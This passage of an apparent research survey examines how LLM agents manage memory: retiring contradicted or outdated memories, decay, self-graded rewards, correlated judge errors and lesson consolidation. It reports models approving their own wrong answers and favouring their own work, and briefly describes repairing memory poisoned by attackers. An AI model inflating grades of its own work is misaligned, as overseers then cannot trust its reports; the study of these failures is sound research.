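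A useless memory can also gain credit from the memories retrieved with it. Simsek paired a memory of usefulness 0.90 with one of 0.05, and when the system always retrieved both, each scored about 0.49. In a further test with real sentences and an ordinary text search, the score of an outdated note about Czechoslovakia fell from 0.97 to 0.17 after the questions changed, dropping below 0.4 after about 200 tasks. But a general note on Python lists, which did not help with reversing a list, finished at 0.77, the same as the note that did help. The score also depends on someone or something other than the agent deciding what counts as success, which in these tests was a simulator or a keyword match.

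### Retiring what new evidence contradicts

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, file each memory under a key that identifies its subject, such as a user's preference or the right tool for a type of file. New evidence under the same key either supports the memory or conflicts with it. The system estimates the memory's validity as

(supports + 1) / (supports + conflicts + 2)

and retires it if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. It also retires a memory if the recent success rate under its key drops below 0.34, once there are at least three results to go by. This second condition avoids the long delay in the telephone example, because a few recent failures can outweigh a good record. Retired memories go into an archive that ordinary retrieval ignores, and later evidence can bring them back.

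In the main test, a program chose a tool for each of 160 tasks, and a hidden rule determined which tool worked. The rule stayed stable for 40 tasks, shifted slightly for 40, reversed for 40 and returned to its original form for the last 40. A fixed procedure rather than a language model made the choices, so that differences between runs came from the memory. Zhou and colleagues ran the test 50 times, then repeated it with real data files and software. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded during the reversal.

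| Memory rule | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything (append-only) | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Clear memory after a detected failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Retire contradicted memories (TEPA) | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Keeping everything was worse than having no memory, because the program went on following advice that had stopped working. TEPA failed on about two of the 40 tasks, mostly just after the change, before it had enough contrary evidence. Without its retirement step, it scored 0.211. A rule that preferred recent memories also stayed near 0.21, probably because these memories recorded successes, so the newest entry after the reversal was still for the old tool. Over all four phases, TEPA's advantage over keeping everything was smaller, at 0.167, because old memories do no harm while the world stays the same.

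As in the two-memory model, the correction comes from outside the loop. Here it comes from the result of each task, which does not depend on what the program has stored about the tool.

Other results limit the claim. In a test of changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tried out new memories before adopting them scored 0.872 during the reversal, against 0.138 for a system that kept everything. But a system with no memory scored 0.837, and over the whole test it was statistically indistinguishable from TEPA. Retiring memories removed the harm that memory had caused, but did not make having memory clearly better than having none. The tests also supplied the keys, and when Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of them in the simulated-tool test, success during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. On a public benchmark, TEPA answered 89% of questions about single changed facts, no more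 than a simple store that overwrites the old value. With a very long history, TEPA answered none, while a system that kept everything answered 35%.

### Decay by type of fact

A western scrub jay that has hidden worms and peanuts goes back for the worms while they are fresh and for the peanuts once the worms have rotted. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, apply the idea to agents. When the system stores a memory, a language model classifies it as stable knowledge, a procedure, a detail of the current task or something ephemeral, and estimates how perishable it is (π) and how long it should stay useful (τ). Its usefulness after a time t is

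usefulness = V × exp(−π × t/τ)

where V is its base value. Time runs from the moment of storage, so recall does not reset it. With values typical of their test, today's meeting room (π = 0.9, τ = 1 session) keeps 7% of its value after three sessions, while the user's occupation (π = 0.05, τ = 100 sessions) keeps 98% after fifty.

The test asked 1,320 questions about memories of different ages. An answer counted as correct overall only if it gave the right fact and correctly judged whether it was still valid. Removing decay by type lowered overall accuracy from 37.1% to 35.8%, and accuracy on the facts alone from 39.8% to 39.1%. Accuracy in judging validity stayed at 82.3%. These changes were small, but the paper's "generalisation gap" fell from 10.8 to 1.9, and Bhandari and colleagues base their case for decay on that drop.

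The gap concerns memories 8 to 12 sessions old, an age that they held out from calibration, and compares them with younger and older ones:

gap = accuracy at 3–5 sessions + accuracy at 20–25 sessions − 2 × accuracy at 8–12 sessions

The gap is 0 if accuracy at the held-out age equals the average of its neighbours, and a gap of 10.8 means accuracy is 5.4 points below that average. Yet Bhandari and colleagues treat a positive gap as a sign of good generalisation, so either the formula or the interpretation has the wrong sign. If the formula is right, removing decay made performance more even. Whichever sign is correct, the gap does not seem to measure skill, because random answers scored 7.1 and a language model with no memory scored 18.1. All the figures come from a single run. The ablation therefore shows that decay changed how accuracy varied with age, but not that decay helped.

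In the same test, a language model that retrieved memories and wrote its own answers reached 62.7% combined accuracy. This rose to 67.2% when its input also gave each memory's age and explained which kinds of fact expire. Telling the model a memory's age may work better than hiding old memories. On a separate task about facts that later statements replace, the decaying memory scored 7.63 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer, while three searches without decay scored between 20 and 23. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the low score to decay suppressing facts the task required.

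### What a wrong deletion costs

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) varied the share of wrong labels to measure how such errors affect accuracy when outdated memories are dropped. Each question came with about ten memories, labelled as current or out of date, and three language models answered it either with every memory or without those labelled out of date. When all the labels were right, dropping the memories labelled out of date raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points. When each label had a 50% chance of being replaced by a wrong one, dropping them lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Dropping them broke even when 67% to 76% of labels were right, depending on the model.

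The type of error also mattered. In a test of one model with a 40% error rate, dropping memories scored 10.7 points higher than keeping everything when the errors only left outdated facts in place. When the errors only removed current facts, it scored 3.3 points lower. That loss could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of error was too large for chance to explain. A model that sees both an old and a new address may still choose the new one, but it can't do so if the new one has been removed.

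*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair an agent's memory after an attacker has inserted harmful records. The method adds random noise to each memory's embedding and gradually lowers the weight of memories that respond abnormally. A separate step restores the weight of stable memories with a record of successful use. With both steps, an agent working on health records answered 85.03% of ordinary questions correctly. Without restoration, it answered 67.38% correctly, slightly less than the 70.83% it scored with no defence. Removing restoration also cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 61.20% to 38.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from restoring harmless memories that the method had suppressed.

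Under their formula, a memory without a record of successful use decays even if nothing about it looks suspicious. At the setting for health records, it loses a third of its weight per round and falls below the archive threshold of 0.1 after six rounds. The test for suspicion flags any memory that scores more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would flag about a fifth of the memories, even in a store that nobody had poisoned.

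Mild pruning does less damage. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, stored conversations as a graph of 27,021 linked items and removed the 9.8% that scored lowest on recency, use, connections and age. The share of 500 questions answered correctly fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a net loss of eight answers that could be due to chance. They conclude that some of the removed items were still useful, but they did not compare their rule with random pruning. If each of the 150 correct answers had depended on one item, removing a random tenth of the items would have lost about 15 answers, which is within the paper's margin of error. The result therefore shows that about a tenth of the items could be removed with little loss, but not that removing the lowest-scoring items works better than removing items at random.

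### Rare but vital facts

An average over hundreds of questions can hide the loss of the most important memories. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that rules favouring recently used memories may delete knowledge that an agent seldom needs but cannot decide correctly without. A user may mention an allergy once, for example, and it may not be relevant again for months.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, compressed the cache in which a model holds its working record of a conversation, keeping the 20% that each selection method ranked highest. Like decay by age, this requires choosing what to discard before anyone knows the next question. Over 100 constructed conversations, the model recalled health facts and other personal details mentioned in passing 0–1% of the time, compared with 97% with the full cache. The best method ranked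 these facts above the middle of the conversation, but the 20% limit left room for only about seven freely chosen blocks of text out of 161. Recall returned to 96.5% only when the cache kept 80% of its contents. In 99% of failures the assistant asked for the missing information instead of inventing it, which is safer but leaves the user responsible for remembering.

One option is to exempt some classes of fact. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping safety-critical facts in a separate store that people can inspect. An exemption works only if the system recognises which facts qualify, and Bhandari and colleagues warn that their system could silently drop medical information mislabelled as ephemeral. They advise setting an explicit retention policy for sensitive material instead of relying on the classifier. Such a policy should presumably prevent facts from being dropped because they are old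 or unused, but still allow corrections, because a doctor may change a dose or rule out an allergy.

Another response is to archive memories instead of deleting them, as TEPA does. This makes a mistake reversible if something prompts the system to look in the archive. Leaving doubtful memories in view with a warning can lower accuracy. When Vinayaka kept every memory but attached unreliable labels, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than with the same memories unlabelled. Testing a deletion rule on sample questions before switching it on worked better. Vinayaka's test chose between dropping and keeping at each level of label quality and reached 65.5% accuracy, against 64.1% for always dropping and 56.9% for always keeping. Neither archiving nor testing changes the notes that an agent has already derived from a bad memory.

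The case for decay as a safeguard against drift is therefore weak so far. Gradual forgetting can shrink a store with little average loss in performance, but the large gains in accuracy came from evidence that particular memories were wrong, not from their age. The most direct test of forgetting by age in a working loop is TEPA's rule of preferring recent memories. After the reversal, that rule did no better than keeping everything.

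## Agents that grade their own past work

The most reliable rules for retiring bad memories depended on knowing whether a task had succeeded. In a benchmark, an answer key or a simulator provides that information. A deployed agent usually has neither, so in many designs the agent, or a closely related model, grades each piece of work before storing it. User approval can also serve as the score, as in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A wrong grade matters more when the stored work has more influence on what the agent does next.

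### How closely agents copy what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicted the path a car should take over the next few seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. For each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and its outputs for them to use as examples. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

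Similar tasks also tend to have similar correct answers, so the correlation alone does not prove copying. Changing the examples is a better test. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's retrieved outputs with correct paths, its performance improved immediately. When they added noise to its starting examples, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though nothing new entered the memory.

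They then compared four rules for adding work to memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

| What the agent adds | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Work that a model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Work that matches the answer key | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Xiong and colleagues call the last rule human evaluation, but they used the correct answers in place of a human's judgments. Its results are therefore closer to the best human checking could achieve than to what busy reviewers would manage.

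The health-records agent in effect graded itself, because the approval was its own signal that it had finished the task. Compared with no filter, this self-grade still gave about 70% of the improvement that the answer key gave. In the driving task, a model's approval was better than no filter but worse than adding nothing. With either no filter or a model's approval, the driving agent drifted further and further behind a version that received correct examples, but with the answer key it gradually caught up.

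The quality of the grader mattered just as much for deletion. One rule, a form of decay, removed records that the agent had seldom retrieved lately. In memories filtered with the answer key, it cut the number of records by 60% to 83% and changed success by at most 1.5 points. Another rule removed a record after about five retrievals if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. This raised success by 3.8, 0.9 and 4.3 points for the three agents when the answer key was the grader, but changed it by +0.7, −3.0 and −7.6 points when the grader was a model.

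### Stored scores as rewards

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* analyses what happens when the grader is wrong. Each memory holds a task, the agent's answer and a score. Let r be the self-grade and U the true value, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The self-grade bias is then

b = r − U

A wrong answer should be graded 0, so a grade of 0.8 has a bias of 0.8. In tests on factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The method for establishing the correct answers differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

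The paper uses the term Echo Gap when two conditions hold together: wrong memories have inflated scores on average, and the most inflated of them have the most influence on later work. The second condition follows almost automatically if the agent ranks memories by score, because a wrong memory's bias equals its score.

A theorem in the paper describes two channels through which inflation increases the influence of wrong memories. The first is retrieval. Suppose that the chance of recalling a memory with score Q is proportional to

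exp(Q/T)

where T is a temperature, and a lower temperature favours high scores more strongly. Take 10 wrong and 90 right memories with T at 0.5. With honest scores, each wrong memory has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and each right one a weight of exp(2) = 7.39. The wrong memories' share of recalls is 10/(10 + 665), or about 1.5%. If the self-grader gives every wrong memory 0.8, its weight rises to exp(1.6) = 4.95, and the share becomes 49.5/(49.5 + 665), or 6.9%. Wrong memories now come up 4.7 times as often. The theorem puts the upper limit at exp(b/T), here 4.95.

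However, an agent that ignored scores would recall wrong memories 10% of the time. The inflated grades in this example are therefore better than no grades, though much worse than accurate ones. They would be worse than no grades only if wrong memories scored higher than right ones.

Many agents ignore scores in retrieval and choose memories by similarity alone. An inflated score can still matter through the second channel, trust, if the agent sees it beside the memory. The paper treats a memory's influence as its chance of retrieval multiplied by a trust weight τ, which rises with the score. Inflating a wrong memory's score from 0 to b therefore multiplies its influence by τ(b)/τ(0). For example, if an agent gives a case marked "success" four times the weight of one marked "failure", a wrong case marked "success" has four times the influence it should have, however often it is retrieved.

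### Why a second grader often makes the same mistakes

Adjusting all the scores with one formula cannot repair such a memory. If a right and a wrong answer both have a score of 0.8, any formula that uses only the score will give both the same new score. A correction needs new information about each memory, and an obvious source is another model.

According to the paper's error-independence condition, a useful check must track the truth, and its errors must not match those of the original grader. The paper derives this by splitting the check's error into a part that repeats the self-grade bias, βb, and an unrelated remainder. Suppose the system moves every stored score towards the check's score by the best possible amount. The fraction of the variation in bias that this removes is

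(1 − β)²B / ((1 − β)²B + N)

where B is the variance of the bias and N the variance of the remainder. If B and N are equal, a check with β = 0 removes half of the variation and one with β = 0.5 removes a fifth. At β = 1 the check repeats the bias in full and removes nothing, however small its other errors.

The paper tested several checks on 300 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to factual questions. Before correction, the correlation between stored scores and truth was 0.22. The last column shows how much each check changed that correlation.

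| Check | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade bias | Correlation of its scores with truth | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, repeated answers | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Same model as adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
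| Search for outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

The answer key would have added 0.75. The questions were very hard for these models. Of the 144 answers that Haiku approved, only 15 were right, and when all three GPT models agreed on a verdict, they were correct 21% of the time.

The search for evidence clearly worked best, but the test does not show which half of the condition matters more, because no check tracked the truth well while also repeating the grader's errors. The judges may have failed as much because they were inaccurate as because they shared the grader's mistakes. The formula does not rule these judges out either. With a correlation of about 0.3, β would reach 1 only if their errors varied roughly three times as much as the self-grader's.

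Other work confirms that models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

This limits what a panel of judges can add. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

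n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. Independence is not enough by itself either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which together were worth only 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five smaller open ones was worth 3.8. Yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong judges.

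Judges also favour their own work, which is called self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight models showed the bias. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and found that more capable models were often no less biased. Having judges compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Ansari's judges showed self-preference with and without a list of criteria.

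Researchers disagree about how much of this is a preference for one's own work as such. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran that experiment and three others with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often voted for that answer too, which accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. A real but smaller bias remained in about half the cases. Familiar wording may also contribute, since *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favour text that is more predictable to them, whether or not they wrote it.

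For an agent's memory, the cause matters mainly when choosing a remedy. If judges approve wrong answers because the questions are too hard for them, hiding the author's name will help little. A different model as judge will help only if it can answer questions that the first one cannot.

### Correcting grades without an answer key

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* proposes a remedy, LUCID, that uses evidence other than a model's opinion. The paper tested it on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent must answer by writing database queries. The agent followed the design in *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which stores each case as a task, a plan and a reward of 0 or 1. For every question, it retrieved the four most similar past cases. The same model planned the query, wrote it and graded the result. Grades did not affect which cases were retrieved,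 but the agent saw them when planning, so any inflation could only affect how much it trusted those cases.

LUCID changes a case's grade from success to failure if it finds one of these signs of trouble:

- the query crashes, runs out of time or gives different results when run twice;
- it returns nothing although the question expects an answer;
- it searches for a name or similar text that does not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another case.

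These signs miss many wrong queries, but 90% of the cases they flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all cases. Precision (the share of flagged cases that are wrong) matters more here than completeness. If correcting a wrong case gains g and demoting a right one loses h, the correction helps on average when precision exceeds h/(g + h), which is 50% when g = h.

The paper ran the agents on two random orderings of the questions. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the correct result.

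| Agent | First order | Second order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

LUCID beat self-grading by 1.9 points in the first order (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and by 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). Since the agents differed only in their stored grades, this is good evidence that grades affect later work. But the mean gain of 2.9 points is about 45 questions out of 1,534, and the gain in the second order was about twice that in the first. Two orders are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

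Self-graded memory also did slightly better than no memory, by 1.6 points or about 25 questions. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that self-grading made the agent worse than it would have been without a memory. Self-grading achieved only about a third of the improvement that the corrected memory did. A comparison with an agent that saw past cases without grades would have shown whether inflated grades are worse than none, though the example with 100 memories suggests they need not be. A comparison with an agent that had perfect grades would have shown how much room for improvement remained after LUCID.

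### Whether the inflation grew

The theorem about retrieval and trust compares two fixed memories, so it cannot show that errors build up. For that, the paper uses a second model. Let p be the share of approved cases that are wrong. The agent's error rate is e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how much bad cases increase it. If the grader approves wrong answers with probability ℓ and right ones with probability s, the wrong share of newly approved cases is

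eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

On BIRD, the paper estimated e₀ at 0.32, κ at 0.38, ℓ at 0.76 and s at 0.90. With these values, the share of approved cases that are wrong would settle at 45%, compared with 28% without feedback (κ = 0), because errors that enter the memory cause others. The observed share was 42%, and it rose over the run before levelling off. By this account, the drift was substantial but limited, and the memory would fill up with errors only if κ were much larger.

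The close match is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent got 46% of questions wrong overall, and putting that figure into the formula gives 42% without any theory of how the errors arose. The evidence for such a theory therefore depends on κ, which the paper estimated from the agent's error rate. That rate rose from 32% when none of the retrieved cases was wrongly approved to 61% when all of them were. But when a question is about a confusing database, the agent tends to retrieve earlier questions about the same database, which it also got wrong, and it might have failed the new question even without memory. The increase remained when the paper separated simple, moderate and challenging questions, but this removes only part of the problem.

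The agent without a memory had an error rate of 47.6%, slightly higher than the self-graded agent's. If bad memories caused all the errors above 32%, a clean memory would have to prevent about a third of the errors the agent makes without one. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the estimate of κ is too high. One could test this by checking whether the agent without a memory also fails more often on the questions for which the self-graded agent retrieved bad cases.

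LUCID interrupts this loop only where it finds a sign of trouble. It does not regrade later work that the agent based on a bad case.

### When self-grading helps

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* accepts that self-grading can help, citing reported improvements from ReasoningBank, a system that draws lessons from work it has judged itself. According to the paper, self-grading helps when work that looks right usually is right, and becomes risky when looking right is an unreliable sign of being right. The results of Xiong and colleagues are consistent with this. The health-records agent's signal that it had finished was a useful filter, but a model's approval of a car's path was a poor guide to whether the path was close to the correct one.

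Even an accurate grade can mislead an agent if the result was due to luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 tasks, each with two tools, one of which had a clearly better record over hundreds of runs. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, but the tool failed by chance. A language model then wrote a lesson from that run, as ReasoningBank does. A new session of the same model saw the tools' full records, the recent failure and the lesson, and had to choose a tool for the next run.

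Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was smaller when the records included a statement that failures were independent. Six models showed the effect clearly, while it was small or absent in the five from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lucky success with the worse tool had no comparable effect.

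The models could see the full records every time, but this did not completely protect them from a bad lesson. Changing how they wrote the lessons helped more. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the model writing the lesson to conclude that nothing needed to change, the model in the new session chose the worse tool only 3.1% of the time.

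## Agents that keep rewriting their own notes

Nakayashiki's models wrote each lesson once, from a single run. Many agents instead keep revising their lessons, merging new experience into their existing notes. This consolidation is appealing to designers because the full record of a long task may run to thousands of words, most of them about failed searches and irrelevant screens. A lesson such as "heat the food before carrying it to the table" fits on one line and applies to many tasks. An agent that collects such lessons could improve without retraining, much as people turn separate experiences into general knowledge.

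An agent that revises its notes works from the previous version, so each version shapes the next. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reported that when a language model rewrote all of an agent's accumulated notes at every step, the notes could suddenly shrink to a short, uninformative summary, and performance dropped sharply. The paper calls this context collapse.

### Nineteen solved puzzles

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rewriting notes does harm even when the experience behind them is sound. It uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the model must write a program that makes the same change to a new grid. The puzzles combine six ways of selecting objects, such as picking the largest, with seven operations, such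 as recolouring.

GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without a memory. It then went through the same puzzles again, this time with correct solutions supplied, and wrote notes on how to solve them. Inflated self-grades therefore could not explain what followed. With notes written from all 19 puzzles at once, the model solved 18. With notes updated after every puzzle, over ten rounds, it solved 10, or 52.6%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body of the paper gives it as the success rate.)

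Over ten repetitions, the gap was smaller. The continually updated notes averaged 55.8%, and notes written from the whole set averaged 70.0%. Even the better method now fell well short of 19 out of 19, probably in part because the test used only puzzles the model had just solved. A model's success on a puzzle varies between attempts, so such a set will include some that it solved by luck.

A wider set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer estimate. Without memory, GPT-5.4 could solve each one at least half the time, and its average was 58.5%. With notes, the average was 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten. That is a drop of about 20 percentage points, less than half the drop in the first comparison.

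These averages combine puzzles with very different results. After one round of notes, the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. If it had even odds of solving a puzzle, it would fail all ten runs less than once in a thousand times. Its success rate on the other 22 works out to 83%, though without memory it could have averaged at most 63% on them. The first notes helped the model solve some puzzles and prevented it from solving others. After ten rounds, it never solved 13 puzzles and averaged 64% on the other 20, so most of the early benefit was gone.

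### Improvement followed by decline

Zhang and colleagues also gave four models full control of their notes through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete any of them over 400 steps. The table shows the percentage of 50 test puzzles each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
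| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four improved and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes at the end than without them. The size of the decline is uncertain because the best score is the highest of several measurements, so luck tends to inflate it. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without memory. The same problem affects a comparison of seven published memory systems, each of which fell from its best score in at least one setting. Some decline would appear even if the notes stayed equally good, because no later score can be higher than the best.

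The pattern also appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop. With Agent Workflow Memory, a system that turns past sessions into reusable procedures, the agent scored 0.64 after learning from 8 examples but 0.20 after 128, the same as without any memory.

### Separating the rewriting from the data

Both sets of notes on the 19 puzzles came from the same solutions, so the gap between them must come from how the model processed those solutions. In the same comparison in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, continual updating scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass. Zhang and colleagues also ruled out input length as the main cause, because padding the input with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Optimising the solver's prompt raised accuracy with the damaged notes from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the optimised prompt told the model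 to treat the notes as tentative hints and ignore them when they conflicted with its own reasoning.

They then compared the model's notes with the solutions it had written them from. On 50 unseen puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% without memory and 76.6% with the solutions to 400 past puzzles in its input. With notes updated after each of those 400 puzzles, it solved only 43.2%. To find out where the information was lost, they restricted what the model could do at each update.

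| What the model may do at each update | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite notes | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, with the old ones in view | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the original solutions and write no notes | 76.6 |

The paper concludes that rewriting existing notes does the most damage, but that is hard to establish from these figures. Forbidding both rewriting and deletion raised accuracy by 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation across ten runs of the unrestricted version. Hiding the old notes as well added another 20 points. Reading old notes while writing new ones seems to do as much harm as editing them, at least when updates come after every puzzle. The remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% may have little to do with errors in the notes, because past solutions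 described in words instead of code gave 70.4%.

Hiding the old notes is impractical because the model can't remove duplicates it can't see. With updates after every eight puzzles, the notes eventually became too long for its input. Updating less often is easier to arrange. When the model had to consolidate its notes every 32 puzzles, its accuracy after 400 puzzles was 59.0%, compared with 43.2% when it had to do so after each one, perhaps because it could see which puzzles belonged together.

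Letting the model decide whether to consolidate had mixed results. In some experiments, models with this choice kept mostly original solutions and beat those that had to consolidate. But in the ten-run averages, free choice was 6 points better with updates after every puzzle, 8 points worse with batches of eight and 4 points worse with batches of 32.

The puzzle test also gives raw records an unusual advantage. Six ways of selecting objects and seven operations make only 42 combinations, so 400 solutions include nearly ten of each on average, and a new puzzle will usually have a close match. Records still did better than lessons in ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini completed 91.1% of tasks with all its records, 75.3% with the best of three lesson-writing systems, and 51.6% without memory. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the best lesson-writing system slightly outperformed the best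 set of records for two of four models.

A language model had already condensed each episode in the household "records," so they were not completely raw. Condensing an episode once therefore seems much less harmful than repeatedly merging the results.

### How the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three kinds of failure. One is wrong grouping, in which the model merges tasks that need different methods. In one of their experiments, after 190 updates on 19 puzzles, the only note left was an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. A new puzzle required only removing all objects of one colour. GPT-5.4 got all ten test grids right without notes, but with this note it looked for a frame and got all ten wrong.

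A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In one ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano updated a set of notes 200 times. After 20 updates there were 42 notes with distinct advice, including that cooling an object usually takes fewer steps than heating it. After 200 there were 38, and 21 of them began with an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp, which only one of the six task types requires. Another model completed 35 of 48 tasks with the earlier notes, 16 with the later ones and 15 with no notes. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger one might have done less damage.

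In WebShop, one of the agent's eight procedures was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable". GPT-5.4-mini turned the page 421 times in 50 sessions and made 7 perfect purchases. After Zhang and colleagues deleted that procedure, page turns fell to 181 and perfect purchases rose to 14. This was a single run, but a second model also improved, from 18 perfect purchases to 23.

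A popularity score can hide such changes. In ExpeL, another lesson-writing system, the top lesson began as specific advice on examining one object with another and had 28 votes. By the end of the run it had 99 votes, but it had become general advice to prioritise actions that advance the current goal. Each edit added a vote and kept the earlier ones, so most of the votes were for previous wordings.

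The third failure is overfitting, in which a lesson fits past examples too closely. When the model was given only puzzles of one type, its notes still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, one lesson was to put a heated mug in the cabinet, although other heating tasks require a countertop or a shelf.

### How an error survives the deletion of its source

Deleting the bad lesson, the obvious remedy suggested by the WebShop result, might not fix the error permanently. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes how the error could come back, a process it calls error reproduction. Suppose a household agent has stored a faulty lesson to search every cabinet before using the microwave. The agent follows the lesson, eventually heats the food and stores a record of the successful task. Someone then deletes the lesson. At the next consolidation, the model processes the record,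 in which a search of the cabinets came before success, and writes the same advice again.

It breaks one round of this process into three probabilities:

chance of storing a faulty lesson by this route = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the model consolidates at least one record made while a faulty lesson was in the agent's input, α is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty, and η is the chance that the system stores it. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability for a single round is 18%, which doesn't imply that errors multiply.

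Deleting the original lesson leaves behind the records made under its influence and any lessons already derived from them, so a rollback would have to deal with those too. If the system logged which lessons were in the agent's input during each task, it could exclude the affected records from consolidation, making q zero, or trace and delete the derived lessons. A reliable check on new lessons would lower η.

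The direct evidence for error reproduction is weak. The paper flagged a lesson as harmful if the success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks that used it than on tasks that did not. In most of six settings, lessons derived from records with a flagged "parent" were themselves flagged more often, by as much as 55 points, but the paper presents this only as an association. The test also penalises lessons that agents use mainly on hard tasks, as Simsek's success score does, so new lessons drawn from records of those tasks could look harmful too.

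### Discarding each lesson after use

The paper's proposed design, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of tasks and their outcomes but never stores a lesson. For each new task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or has a model write temporary guidance from them. This guidance can describe actions that worked, set out a broader strategy or warn against past mistakes. The agent chooses the option with the best results on similar tasks, after a small deduction for options that require writing guidance and a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

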